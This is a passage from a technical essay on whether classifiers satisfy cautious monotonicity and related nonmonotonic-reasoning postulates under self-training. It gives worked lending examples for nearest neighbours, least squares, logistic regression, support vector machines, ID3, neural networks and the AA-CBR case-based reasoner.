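Stalnaker's composers example therefore doesn't count against rational monotonicity for these classifiers, because they label every input, whereas his reasoner had no opinion on whether Verdi and Satie were compatriots. For such a classifier, all four postulates are equivalent, so they can be tested together by adding an example with the label the classifier already predicts, retraining, and checking whether any prediction changes.

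### From one addition to any number

Operators rarely add one example at a time. Paulino-Passos and Toni describe a cautiously monotonic classifier as "closed" under self-training, meaning that its predictions all stay the same when it is retrained with added examples that it labelled itself. This property follows from the condition on single additions.

1. Let x1, x2, …, xn be inputs without observed labels. Add x1 to D with the label that the classifier predicts. This example is a conclusion of D, so by cautious monotonicity every prediction stays the same, including the predictions for x2 to xn.
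2. The retrained classifier therefore gives x2 the same label as before. Adding x2 with that label again adds a conclusion of the current training set, so again no prediction changes.
3. Continue in the same way up to xn.

As in any cumulative system, the order in which examples are added makes no difference. Adding all n examples at once produces the same final training set, and so the same predictions. The operator gets the same labels whether they label the whole batch with the original classifier or retrain after each example. It also follows that self-training can never improve such a classifier.

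The derivation uses cautious monotonicity at n different training sets, so the condition has to hold at each of them, not just the current one. Suppose a lender's software gives every applicant the most common label on file until the file reaches 1,000 examples, and then switches to nearest neighbours. With 998 examples on file, mostly repayments, the lender can add any single prediction without changing the others. Adding two makes the software switch methods, and every applicant whose nearest borrower defaulted now gets a different prediction.

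*Nonmonotonic Logics and Semantics* defines cautious monotonicity so that any set of one's own conclusions can be added to the premises at once, rather than only one at a time. It interprets the postulate to mean that "non-monotonicity cannot be caused by the deduction process itself". For a classifier, this means that a prediction can change only after the classifier receives an example whose label it did not predict.

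### What the property leaves open

A classifier that predicts repayment for everyone is cautiously monotonic, because no addition to the file can change its predictions. If 30% of applicants default, it is wrong about 30% of them, however many defaults are added to the file. Cautious monotonicity therefore does not guarantee accuracy. Paulino-Passos and Toni say that their formal properties need not bring better results in practice, and they left the empirical comparison for later work. Paulino Passos, in *Non-monotonicity in case-based reasoning and explanations with applications to legal reasoning*, presents such properties as a way to judge how well a model agrees with human reasoning, which is separate from how often it is right.

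Cautious monotonicity also does not limit how much predictions can change after an outcome the classifier did not predict. Suppose a lender has 100 borrowers on file, all with different ratios, of whom 50 repaid and 50 defaulted. Its classifier predicts the more common label for everyone, and predicts repayment in a tie. This classifier is cautiously monotonic, since adding its own predictions to the data only raises the count of the label it already predicts. It currently predicts repayment for every applicant. If one more borrower defaults, defaults outnumber repayments 51 to 50, and the classifier predicts default for every applicant. Cautious monotonicity permits this because the classifier had not predicted the new default, so a lender who wants to rule out such reversals needs a different guarantee.

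The construction also does not record where a label came from. If the lender's classifier predicts repayment at 35%, the example (35, repay) is the same premise whether the lender watched a borrower repay or stored the prediction. In this construction, closure under self-training therefore also requires that observed outcomes which agree with the classifier leave it unchanged. A lender who wants only closure can mark the classifier's own predictions and leave them out of training. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way can still revise its prediction at 45% after a borrower at 35% repays. But its premises then carry a mark that the examples (x, y) lack, so the collapse theorem no longer applies when the classifier stores its own predictions.

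### Random training and repeated examples

C(D, x) must have a single value, so training twice on the same data must produce the same classifier. Most neural networks break this assumption because training starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order. Paulino-Passos and Toni acknowledge this, but reply that researchers who explain the outputs of such classifiers also approximate them with fixed functions, and that the assumption suits their own case-based classifier.

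With random training, the same D can yield (x, +) in one run and (x, −) in the next, so consistency fails even with no added examples. A developer can restore it by fixing the random seed, the number used to generate the software's random choices. C is then a function again, and the theorem applies. But adding one example can still change the order in which the algorithm visits the others, which may alter predictions for reasons unrelated to the example's content. A classifier whose predictions change in this way violates cautious monotonicity, but we learn little from the violation about how it uses evidence.

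The construction also treats D as a set, in which an example is either present or absent, but real training data is a list that can contain the same example many times. Suppose a lender's file has borrowers at 30% and 40% who repaid and borrowers at 50% and 56% who defaulted, and the classifier follows the majority among the three nearest borrowers.

- For an applicant at 40%, the three nearest are the borrowers at 40%, 30% and 50%, so the classifier predicts repayment.
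- For an applicant at 46%, the three nearest are those at 50%, 40% and 56%, so it predicts default.

A second borrower at 40% then repays, as predicted. If D is a set, it already contains (40, repay), so nothing changes. If D is a list, the three borrowers nearest to the applicant at 46% are now the one at 50% and the two at 40%, and the prediction changes to repayment.

The collapse theorem also holds when the training data is a list rather than a set. Its proof uses only the facts that D + p is another training set and that every training set gives each input exactly one label. However, the class of classifiers that satisfy the condition changes, because adding a duplicate changes a list but not a set. Tests of a real system should therefore include duplicates of examples already in the training data.

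### Classifiers that abstain

If a classifier may abstain, completeness fails and the postulates are no longer equivalent. For example, a rule for inputs on the number line might answer + if a + example lies within distance 1 and otherwise abstain. From the single example (0, +), it labels 0.8 as + and abstains on 1.5. After we add (0.8, +), it labels 1.5 as +, because the nearest + example is now 0.7 away.

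Cut fails here. D yields (0.8, +), and adding (0.8, +) to D yields (1.5, +), but D alone doesn't yield (1.5, +). The rule is fully monotonic, and therefore cautiously monotonic, because adding an example never moves the existing + examples further away, so the rule never withdraws an answer.

A cautiously monotonic classifier that abstains therefore may not be closed under self-training. If the operator stores predictions at 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and so on, the hundredth is at 80, and the rule then labels everything up to 81 as +, all based on one observation at 0. The classifier never withdrew an answer, so an operator who monitors only lost conclusions would see no problem. When a classifier can abstain, closure requires cut as well as cautious monotonicity.

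Two other rules show that the remaining postulates are also distinct. The first is the distance rule, modified to abstain on every input once the file contains a − example. It still satisfies cautious monotonicity because it only ever answers +, so adding its own conclusions to the file never adds a − example. From (0, +), it abstains on the input 50. Adding (50, −) to the file then makes it withdraw its answer for 0.8. This violates rational monotonicity, because its earlier conclusions did not rule out (50, −).

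The other is a single-example rule. With one stored example, it gives every input that example's label. With more, it labels only the stored inputs and abstains on any stored with conflicting labels. From (0, +) it labels everything +. After we add its conclusion (1, +), it labels only 0 and 1, so cautious monotonicity fails. Cut holds because storing a conclusion never produces a new one.

| Rule | Cautious monotonicity | Cut | Rational monotonicity |
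|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | holds | fails | holds |
| Distance rule that stops at any − example | holds | fails | fails |
| Single-example rule | fails | holds | fails |

These verdicts depend on what abstaining means. Paulino-Passos and Toni let D yield not-(x, y) only if the classifier gives x a label other than y, so a classifier that abstains on x neither asserts nor denies anything about it. They note that letting D yield not-(x, y) whenever C(D, x) is not y would work equally well for classifiers that always answer. They preferred the first definition because it extends to classifiers that sometimes abstain, which they left for future work.

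In the second version, an abstention counts as a denial. From (0, +), the distance rule then yields not-(1.5, +), but it no longer does once we add (0.8, +). Every example is again either concluded or denied, so the collapse theorem applies again and the distance rule fails all four postulates. The second version better describes a lender whose staff reject every applicant on whom the classifier abstains. They could reject an applicant on Monday and approve the same applicant on Tuesday just because the classifier had stored one of its own predictions in between.

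### Built-in bias as a revisable assumption

Fifteen years earlier, Datteri, Hosni and Tamburrini (2005), in *Machine Learning from Examples*, had connected learning algorithms with cautious monotonicity in a different way. Donald Gillies had argued that machine learning refutes Karl Popper's rejection of induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Datteri and colleagues replied that learning programs do not need a special inductive inference, because one can redescribe them as deducing conclusions from background assumptions.

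Datteri and colleagues' main example is ID3, Ross Quinlan's algorithm for learning decision trees. A decision tree classifies an input by testing its attributes in sequence. ID3 puts the attributes that best separate the positive from the negative examples near the top and stops growing the tree once it fits the training data, so it favors informative tests and short trees. Following Tom Mitchell's textbook, Datteri and colleagues define a learner's inductive bias as a minimal set of assertions B such that every label the learner gives follows deductively from B, the training data and the description of the input.

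If B is fixed, this account leads to a contradiction whenever additional data makes the learner drop a conclusion. Suppose a learner predicts + for x from D, and − for x from a larger set E that contains D. Each prediction must follow deductively from B and the training set used. Deduction is monotonic, so B and E together imply both + and −, which means that B contradicts E. One could avoid this by adding to each training set the premise that it contains all the data, but then enlarging the training set would replace that premise as well as add new ones.

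Datteri and colleagues use a method of Makinson's to make the background assumptions, K, revisable. When the data D contradict K, the reasoner considers every maximal part of K that is consistent with D, meaning a part to which no further assumption from K can be added without contradiction. D |~ p if p follows deductively from D together with each of these parts separately. In their example, a robot steers on the assumption that its surroundings are cluttered with obstacles, and drops the assumption when its sensor data contradict it.

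For the lender, K might contain the assumptions that applicants below 40% repay and that applicants at 40% or above default. If a borrower at 35% repays, this is consistent with both assumptions, and the lender keeps every conclusion. If a borrower at 42% repays, the lender must drop the second assumption and can no longer draw a conclusion about the applicant at 45%.

Datteri and colleagues report that this relation satisfies cautious monotonicity. The proof resembles the one for preferential models, with parts of K in place of states. Suppose D |~ p and D |~ q, and let K' be any maximal part of K that is consistent with D + p.

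1. K' is also consistent with D, so it lies inside some maximal part K'' that is consistent with D.
2. Since D |~ p, D and K'' together imply p. So K'' is consistent with D + p as well.
3. K' was already maximal for D + p, so K' and K'' are the same. Since D |~ q, D and K' together imply q.

This guarantee applies to an idealised reasoner, not to ID3. Datteri and colleagues say that ID3-like systems only propose hypotheses, while a fully autonomous learner would also retract assumptions that fail. ID3 builds a tree from whatever data it receives, without checking which assumptions survive. Paulino-Passos and Toni's construction starts from the predictions an algorithm actually makes, so it applies to ID3 directly and leaves open whether ID3 has the property. The revisable-assumptions relation also leaves many inputs without a label, as it did for the applicant at 45%, so the collapse theorem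 does not cover it.

Roth (1995), in *Learning to Reason*, went in the opposite direction and treated default reasoning as a learning problem. Roth starts from the ideas that commonsense reasoning is inductive and that missing information can be as informative as observed information. A reasoner therefore learns functions over a generalised domain, which includes incomplete descriptions as inputs. In the Tweety example, a learner could see many birds whose descriptions don't mention penguins, and some birds described as penguins. Most of the first group fly, and none of the second do. The learner would learn to answer "flies" for the first kind of description and "does not fly" for the second, without any rule about exceptions.

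Roth translated standard test problems for default reasoning into this form and proved that a program can learn the resulting functions efficiently. According to *Learning in Order to Reason*, Roth's Harvard thesis from the same year, the approach avoids many of the difficulties that default formalisms have in representing knowledge.

Roth adds facts about the case at hand, whereas Paulino-Passos and Toni add training examples. A learned function can also violate cautious monotonicity when facts are added. Suppose it concludes from "bird" alone that Tweety flies and has feathers. "Bird" and "bird with feathers" are different inputs, and the learner may have seen different examples of each, so it need not answer "flies" for both.

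## Proving whether a learning algorithm has the property

Published accounts disagree about whether self-training changes a classifier, and each is true of some learning algorithms. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, explain that practitioners add self-labelled examples a portion at a time because adding them all at once would produce a classifier that performs identically to the initial one. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *Optimistic Semi-supervised Least Squares Classification*, write that when a classifier assigns definite classes to new examples and trains on them, the new fit will generally differ from the old one.

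To prove that an algorithm is cautiously monotonic, we must show that for every training set D and every input x, adding x to D with its predicted label changes no prediction. One counterexample is enough to disprove it. We derived the unattributed proofs and counterexamples below from this definition, and they are short enough to check by hand.

### Choosing the first rule that fits

Suppose a learner has a list of candidate rules in a fixed order and always uses the first rule that agrees with every training example. The lender's list might contain the cut-offs 50%, 40%, 60%, 30% and 70%, in that order, where each rule predicts default for any ratio above its cut-off. With one borrower at 20% who repaid and one at 60% who defaulted, the learner uses the 50% cut-off. This learner is cautiously monotonic:

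1. Let h be the first rule that fits D. Every earlier rule contradicts some example in D.
2. If we add x with the label h gives it, those examples are still there, so every earlier rule still contradicts one of them.
3. h fits D and the new example, so h is still the first rule that fits.

The lender can therefore store "repay" for applicants at 35% and 45% without changing the cut-off. If an applicant at 45% defaults, the 50% cut-off no longer fits the data, and the learner moves to 40%. The list of rules is a ranked model in which each rule is a state with its own rank, so the learner also satisfies rational monotonicity.

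The proof requires an order that does not depend on the data and a rule that fits the data. No rule fits if two borrowers at 30% have different outcomes.

It might seem more sensible to let all the rules that fit vote, with more plausible rules getting more weight. Voting breaks cautious monotonicity. Suppose three rules fit the data and make these predictions about two applicants, Ann and Bob:

| Rule | Weight | Ann | Bob |
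|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | repay | repay |
| B | 25 | repay | default |
| C | 40 | default | default |

The vote predicts that Ann will repay (60 to 40) and that Bob will default (65 to 35). If we add Ann's predicted repayment to the data, rule C no longer fits. Rules A and B remain, and A outvotes B by 35 to 25, so the prediction for Bob changes to repayment. Voting gives the most accurate predictions possible if the weights are accurate probabilities, but it violates cautious monotonicity for the same reason that a system that accepts probable conclusions does. A learner that used only the rule with the largest weight would choose C, predict default for both applicants, and keep both predictions after either was added to the data.

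### Choosing the rule with the fewest errors

Real data rarely fits any simple rule exactly. Empirical risk minimisation chooses, from a fixed set of candidate rules, the one with the smallest total loss on the training examples. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, and a fixed order of the rules settles ties.

Suppose the learner chooses h on D, and we add x with the label h gives it. The error count of h stays the same, and every other rule's count stays the same or rises by one. A rule that had more errors than h still has more. A rule that tied with h but ranked below it in the fixed order either still ties and ranks below it or now has more errors. So the learner chooses h again, and no prediction changes. This learner is therefore cautiously monotonic even on data that no rule fits.

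*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) uses similar arithmetic. In active learning, a program chooses some examples for a person to label and infers the labels of the rest. If two rules make the same predictions on all the examples with inferred labels, those examples add the same amount to both error counts. Wrong inferred labels therefore don't change the difference between the two rules' error rates.

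The argument extends beyond error counts. Suppose a learner picks the rule with the smallest sum of losses on the examples plus a fixed penalty for that rule, such as a penalty on complexity, and breaks ties by a fixed order. If no other rule has a smaller loss on a new example than the current rule h, adding that example leaves h in place, because h's total rises by no more than any other rule's. For error counts, an example labelled with h's own prediction always meets this condition, because h has no loss on it. For other common losses, whether it does depends on how the program encodes the label.

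The minimisation must also be exact. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, which is one reason most programs minimise a smoother loss instead.

### Averaged losses with a fixed penalty

Many programs minimise the average loss plus a penalty, instead of the total loss plus a penalty. The learned classifier is the same if the penalty is also divided by the number of examples. If the penalty's weight stays fixed as examples are added, cautious monotonicity can fail.

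Suppose rule g makes 1 error on 10 examples and rule h makes 3, but g is more complex and its penalty is 0.19 larger. The learner picks g by a small margin. It then labels an eleventh example with g, and h gives the same label.

| Training set | Average loss of g | Average loss of h | Average loss of g minus h, plus 0.19 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.100 | 0.300 | −0.010 | g |
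| 11 examples | 0.091 | 0.273 | +0.008 | h |

The eleventh example gave no reason to prefer h, but the learner switched to h because h's two extra errors count for less among 11 examples than among 10, while the difference in penalties stayed at 0.19. Every prediction on which g and h differ therefore changes. Examples on which the rules disagree don't cause this problem. If h had disagreed with the eleventh label, it would have had 4 errors out of 11, and g would have won more clearly.

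Amini and colleagues' objective for self-training has a fixed-weight penalty but averages the observed and self-labelled examples separately. With error counts, the current rule remains optimal, because the self-labelled average is zero for the rule that supplied the labels and at least zero for every other rule, and the observed average does not change. The dilution occurs when an operator appends self-labelled examples to the main file and averages over all of it. It also occurs when real outcomes arrive that agree with the classifier, because those belong in the observed average.

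### Least squares and the leave-one-out lemma

A least-squares classifier codes the two classes as −1 and +1, fits a straight line that minimises the sum of squared differences from these codes, and predicts + wherever the line is above zero. From the examples (−1, −1) and (1, 1), it fits the line f(x) = x, so the class boundary is at x = 0.

For an input at x = 3, the line's output is 3 and the predicted class is +. The operator can store either the output (a soft label) or the class, coded +1 (a hard label). With the soft label 3, the new point lies exactly on the line, so the line doesn't move. With the hard label +1, the old line misses the new point by 2, giving a squared loss of 4. The best line is now f(x) = x/2 − 1/6, and its boundary is at 1/3. An input at 0.2, which the classifier had labelled +, is now labelled −. The new + example moves the boundary, even though it is far inside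 the + region, because squared loss penalizes outputs above +1 even when the predicted class is correct.

Krijthe and Loog study a third option, which limits each soft label to the range of the class codes because a true label can't lie outside it. They code the classes as 0 and 1, which correspond to −1 and +1 here. The table shows where the boundary lies after we add one self-labelled input to the two original examples.

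| Added input | Unlimited soft label | Soft label limited to [−1, 1] | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1/7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Limited soft labels change the fit only when the line's output is outside the range, as it is at x = 3. Krijthe and Loog explain that this is how their soft-label method learns from unlabelled inputs. They trace the idea to Yates, who in 1933 filled in missing outcomes with the values that a regression on the complete data predicted. Yates wanted a convenient way to deal with the gaps, and an unchanged fit suits that purpose.

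The first column of the table is an instance of the leave-one-out lemma, which Craven and Wahba (1979), in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions*, proved for smoothing splines. A smoothing spline is the curve that minimises the average squared error on the data plus λ times a measure of how rough the curve is. Craven and Wahba remove one data point, fit the curve to the rest, put the point back with the value that this curve predicts for it, and fit again. The lemma states that the second fit equals the first. The proof compares the fitted curve h with any other curve f:

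1. Without the point, h has a smaller total than f, because h minimises the total.
2. With the point back, the total for h is unchanged, because h passes through the point exactly.
3. The total for f stays the same or rises, because a squared error can't be negative. So h still has the smaller total.

Craven and Wahba avoid the averaging problem by dividing the sum of squared errors by n, the full number of points, in both fits, even though the fit without the point uses only n − 1. The penalty therefore has the same weight relative to each squared error in both fits.

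They used the lemma to save computation. To find out how badly a curve predicts a point it has not seen, one would normally refit without that point, and then repeat this for every point. The lemma gives the answer from the full fit alone:

error when the point is left out = error when it is included / (1 − a),

where a is how far the fitted value at that point moves when its label rises by one unit. In the example with the hard label at x = 3, the fitted line gives 4/3 there, so the error is 1/3, and a is 5/6. The formula gives (1/3) / (1/6) = 2, so the line fitted without this point would predict 1 + 2 = 3, as the original line did. *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (2022) proves the same formula for kernel least squares, a method that fits curved functions to inputs with many features. Its objective uses a sum of losses and a fixed penalty weight.

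Craven and Wahba wanted to choose λ from the data. If an operator chooses λ again after each addition, its value can change, and the lemma then no longer applies because it compares two fits with the same λ.

The observed examples must also stay in the training set. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) studies a procedure in which each round trains only on new self-labelled inputs. With soft labels and no penalty, the old parameters remain a solution because they minimise the loss on every self-labelled example. This does not hold with a penalty. For example, a learner might fit a model with one weight w and output wx by minimising squared error plus w². Training on the single example (1, 1) gives w = 0.5. Training on both (1, 1) and the self-labelled example (1, 0.5) gives 0.5 again. Training on (1, 0.5) alone gives 0.25, because the observed example is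 no longer there to balance the penalty, and another such round gives 0.125.

### Predictions that stay the same while confidence grows

A Gaussian process is a model that outputs a mean and a variance for every input, where the variance measures how uncertain the prediction is. *Bayesian Optimal Design of Experiments* (2018) gives the formulas for updating it with one more observation. The mean changes in proportion to the gap between the observed value and the predicted mean. If we use the model's own mean as the observation, the gap is zero and the mean stays the same everywhere. The variance still shrinks as it would after a real measurement, because its formula doesn't contain the observed value.

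Suppose the model's variance at some input and the variance of the measurement noise are both 1. One self-label then reduces the model's variance at that input to 0.5. A classifier that uses only the sign of the mean is closed under this kind of self-training, but one that abstains wherever the variance is above 0.6 is not, because it starts to answer at this input after one self-label. The new answer violates cut, but cautious monotonicity holds because the classifier withdraws no answer.

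The self-label also makes the model harder to correct. A real measurement that differed from the mean by 1 would have moved the mean by 1/2 before the self-label, but moves it by only 1/3 afterward.

### Classifiers that output probabilities

Logistic regression and most neural-network classifiers output a probability for each class and minimise the cross-entropy loss. If t is the label, with 1 for + and 0 for −, and q is the predicted probability of +, this loss is −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q). A soft label sets t to a probability. Suppose the classifier gives an input a 70% chance of being +, and we store t = 0.7. The loss on this example is 0.611 at q = 0.7, compared with 0.632 at q = 0.6 and 0.639 at q = 0.8. The loss is smallest at the classifier's own output, so no other rule does better on this example, and the fit doesn't change.

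Xiang and Wahba (1996), in *A Generalized Approximate Cross Validation for Smoothing Splines with Non-Gaussian Data*, proved this version of the leave-one-out lemma for a family of models that includes those for yes-or-no outcomes. *Penalized Likelihood Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces with Randomized Covariate Data* (2010) extends it to uncertain inputs, such as inaccurate measurements. With such inputs, one soft label per example is not enough. For example, if a lender knows only that an applicant's ratio is one of several values, the lemma requires a separate predicted mean for each value.

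If we store the hard label t = 1 instead, the loss is 0.357 at q = 0.7 and 0.223 at q = 0.8. Any rule that gives this label a higher probability now has a lower loss on the example, and training may move the boundary to raise that probability. For example, suppose we fit logistic regression to the inputs −1 (labelled −) and 1 (labelled +), minimising the sum of the losses plus 0.269 times the square of the slope. The fitted slope is 1, the boundary is at 0, and the input 1 gets a 73% probability of being +. If we add the input 1 again with the hard label +, the boundary moves to about −0.38, so an input at −0.2 changes from − to +. Adding it with the soft label 0.73 would have left the fitted model unchanged.

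*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) reports that practitioners mostly use hard labels, which extend the margin of the decision boundary. So people who use self-training usually want the classifier to change. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves a benefit from a related operation, in which the model's predictions replace noisy given labels instead of being added alongside them. Cautious monotonicity does not cover replacement, because replacing a label removes a premise.

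Soft labels give closure under self-training but not cautious monotonicity as Paulino-Passos and Toni define it, because their premises pair each input with a definite class. For example, a lender who uses logistic regression can add any number of its own predictions to the training data as probabilities without changing the model. An actual repayment is a hard label, so adding one still moves the boundary, even if the model had given it a 73% probability. This is reasonable, because only the repayment is new evidence.

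Retraining a classifier on its own hard labels doesn't always change its predictions. Oymak and Gulcu (2020), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, analyse a linear classifier that labels unlimited inputs and refits by least squares on those hard labels alone. They prove that if there is no gap between the two classes and the inputs as a whole follow a single Gaussian distribution, the new weights are a multiple of the old ones, so every prediction stays the same. If there is a gap, the weights can turn towards the correct direction.

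A penalty on the size of the weights also changes their direction, even without a gap. By Oymak and Gulcu's formula, each round multiplies the cotangent of the angle between the classifier and the correct direction by 4/3 when the noise variance and the penalty weight are both 1. A classifier that starts 45 degrees off is about 37 degrees off after one round, so closure fails here, but the classifier improves.

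### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no loss to minimise, and it does not satisfy cautious monotonicity. Suppose the stored examples are 0, labelled −, and 10, labelled +. The classifier labels 4.9 as − and 6 as +. If we add 4.9 with its predicted label −, the nearest example to 6 is now 4.9, at a distance of 1.1, so the predicted label of 6 changes to −.

The failure occurs with any self-label strictly between two neighbouring examples with different labels. The boundary is halfway between those examples, so the self-labelled point replaces one end of the gap and moves the boundary towards the other end. In the example, the boundary starts at 5, and adding 4.9 moves it to 7.45. If the next input is 7.4, the classifier labels it −, and the boundary moves to 8.7. If the one after that is 8.6, the boundary moves to 9.3. These three self-labels extend the − region from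 5 to 9.3, although no observed example lies between 0 and 10. A self-label outside the gap does not move the boundary.

The claim that labelling everything at once changes nothing is partly right for nearest neighbours. If we label 4.9 and 6 together and then add both to the training set, each is its own nearest neighbour and keeps its label. But the boundary is now halfway between them, at 5.45, so the label of a new input at 5.2 changes from + to −.

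### Maximum-margin classifiers

A maximum-margin classifier, also called a hard-margin support vector machine, chooses the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible empty strip on either side. On a line, this boundary is halfway between the closest examples of opposite classes. Trained on −1 (labelled −) and 1 (labelled +), the classifier puts the boundary at 0. If we add 0.2 with its predicted label +, the closest opposite examples are −1 and 0.2, and the boundary moves to −0.4. The predicted label of −0.2 therefore changes from − to +.

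When a boundary can separate the data, this learner is a kind of empirical risk minimisation, since it chooses among the boundaries that make no errors. It lacks the property because it breaks ties by the width of the strip, which depends on the data.

Self-labels outside the strip are harmless. Suppose the new input lies on or beyond the edge of the strip:

1. The old boundary still separates the classes, and its strip is still empty and equally wide.
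2. No other boundary can have gained a wider strip, because adding an example can only narrow a strip or leave it as it was.
3. The boundary with the widest strip is unique, so it is still the old one.

The same division applies to the soft-margin version, which tolerates some errors. It minimises a penalty plus the sum of hinge losses, and the hinge loss is zero for any example on the correct side and outside the strip. A self-label outside the strip therefore adds no loss under the current rule, so no other rule can do better on it. If the self-label is inside the strip, the loss is positive and another rule may reduce it.

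Learning theorists study a related property, the stability of compression schemes. A compression scheme picks out a few training examples and rebuilds the classifier from these alone. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) defines a scheme as stable if removing any of the other examples leaves the rebuilt classifier unchanged. For maximum-margin classifiers, the scheme picks from the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the strip. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024) notes that when the inputs have d features, some set of d + 1 support vectors is enough to rebuild the classifier, and one can remove every other example. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) uses stability to bound the error of these classifiers.

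Stability is weaker than cautious monotonicity. It guarantees that removing an example changes no predictions if the example is not a support vector of the larger training set. In the case above, 0.2 becomes a support vector when we add it, so stability guarantees nothing about it. But after retraining the classifier with one new example, an operator can easily check whether that example is a support vector. If it isn't, no prediction has changed.

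### Greedy decision trees

ID3, the decision-tree algorithm that Datteri and colleagues discussed, is not cautiously monotonic. It picks the attribute for the first test by comparing how mixed the labels remain after each possible split. It measures this with entropy, which is 0 for a group whose labels are all the same and 1 bit per example for a group that is evenly divided. It never reconsiders its choice of first test.

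Suppose a lender has seven borrowers on file:

| Borrowers | Missed a payment before | Self-employed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no | no | repaid |
| 2 | no | yes | repaid |
| 1 | no | yes | defaulted |
| 1 | yes | yes | defaulted |

If the tree first tests for a missed payment, the group without one contains five repayments and one default, which leaves 3.90 bits of entropy in total. The other group has one borrower and leaves none. If the tree first tests for self-employment, the self-employed group contains two repayments and two defaults, which leaves 4.00 bits, and the other group leaves none. ID3 therefore tests for a missed payment first. The finished tree predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment and repayment for everyone else.

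The lender now adds an eighth borrower, who works for an employer, has never missed a payment, and repaid, as the tree predicted. The group without a missed payment now has six repayments and one default, so the test for missed payments leaves 4.14 bits of entropy. The test for self-employment still leaves 4.00 bits, so ID3 now puts it first. The new tree predicts repayment for every applicant who is not self-employed, because all four such borrowers on file repaid.

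For an applicant who is not self-employed but has missed a payment, the first tree predicts default and the second predicts repayment. The only difference in their training data is one more reliable borrower with a clean record.

Both trees make one error on the file, before and after the addition. A learner that compared whole trees by error count and broke ties by a fixed order would have kept its original tree. ID3 loses the prediction because it compares first tests instead of finished trees, and adding a correct label can make the current first test look worse.

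### Neural networks

The leave-one-out lemma does not restrict the shape of the functions that a learner chooses from, and Xiang and Wahba remark that their arguments also apply to neural networks with a penalty on the weights. But the lemma assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly after each example or small batch. It usually stops well before an exact minimum, so there is no known proof that a network trained this way is cautiously monotonic.

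Stopping training early can break the lemma even with soft labels, as a one-weight model shows. The model outputs wx and predicts + when the output is above 0.5. Training starts at w = 0 and visits each example once, each time subtracting a quarter of the slope of the squared error from w. Training on the single example (1, 1) gives w = 0.5. The model then outputs 1.0 for an input of 2 and 0.4 for an input of 0.8, so it predicts − for the second input.

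We now add (2, 1.0), the model's own output, and train again from w = 0. If training visits the new example last, w is already 0.5, so the error on the new example is zero and nothing changes. If training visits it first, w goes from 0 to 1.0 and stays there, because (1, 1) then has no error either. The output at 0.8 is now 0.8, so the prediction changes to +. The old model already fit the new example, but adding it changed the path that training took. Adding examples also lengthens training whenever the developer fixes the number of passes through the data, since each pass takes more steps.

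Oymak and Gulcu give one reason to expect a network to keep many of its predictions when it trains on its own hard labels. Multiplying the network's final outputs by a number larger than 1 leaves every predicted class the same and makes every prediction more confident. With a loss such as cross-entropy, this reduces the loss on all the self-labelled examples, towards zero as the multiplier grows. The network can therefore fit its own labels better without moving its boundary. However, scaling up also increases the loss on any observed example that the network gets wrong, and a penalty on the weights discourages large outputs. Training may then reduce the total loss more by moving the boundary, as logistic regression did in the example above.

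If developers continue training from the current weights, soft labels have no effect on the first step, because the loss on each self-labelled example is already at its minimum at those weights. The observed examples and the weight penalty can still move the weights if the earlier training stopped before reaching a minimum.

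## Repairing a classifier that reasons from past cases

When a learning algorithm violates cautious monotonicity, its operator can sometimes modify it instead of replacing it. Paulino-Passos and Toni modified AA-CBR ("abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning"), the classifier behind their toy legal system, which presumes that a defendant is not guilty. Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Toni introduced AA-CBR in 2016 with legal cases in mind, and researchers later used a version of it to predict whether bills would pass the UK Parliament.

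### How AA-CBR reaches a prediction

In AA-CBR, each case has a set of features and one of two outcomes, + or −. The user chooses one outcome as the default, and the examples below use − as the default. We write {a, b}− for a past case with features a and b and outcome −.

Each past case is an argument for its own outcome. The default is also an argument, with no features. Some arguments attack others, according to two rules:

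- A past case attacks an argument with the opposite outcome if it has all of that argument's features and at least one more. It makes no attack if a third case with the same outcome as the attacker lies between them, with more features than the target and fewer than the attacker.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, because such a case is irrelevant to it.

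For example, {a, b}− attacks {a}+, since it is an exception to the rule that cases with a are positive.

AA-CBR then decides which arguments to accept, using a procedure from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Accept every argument whose attackers all face an attack from some accepted argument.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

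The resulting set is the grounded extension. If it contains the default argument, AA-CBR predicts the default outcome. Otherwise it predicts the other one.

A past case is "nearest" if it is relevant to the new case and no other relevant past case has all its features and more. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that if all the nearest cases have the same outcome, AA-CBR predicts that outcome, provided the file contains no contradictions. A case already on file is its own only nearest case, so AA-CBR reproduces every recorded outcome in a file without contradictions. When the nearest cases disagree, the prediction depends on the attacks.

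### A conviction that changes another verdict

To show that AA-CBR is not cautiously monotonic, Paulino-Passos and Toni use a file with four cases: {a}+, {c}+, {a, b}− and {c, z}−. Both positive cases attack the default. {a, b}− attacks {a}+, and {c, z}− attacks {c}+.

Suppose the new case is {a, b, c}. It lacks z, so it attacks {c, z}−. Nothing attacks {a, b}−, so AA-CBR accepts it and therefore rejects {a}+. Only {c, z}− attacks {c}+, and the new case attacks {c, z}−, so AA-CBR accepts {c}+ in the next round. Since {c}+ attacks the default, AA-CBR rejects the default and predicts +.

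Now suppose the new case is {a, b, c, z}. All four past cases are relevant to it. Nothing attacks {a, b}− or {c, z}−, so AA-CBR accepts both. They attack {a}+ and {c}+, the default's only attackers, so AA-CBR accepts the default and predicts −.

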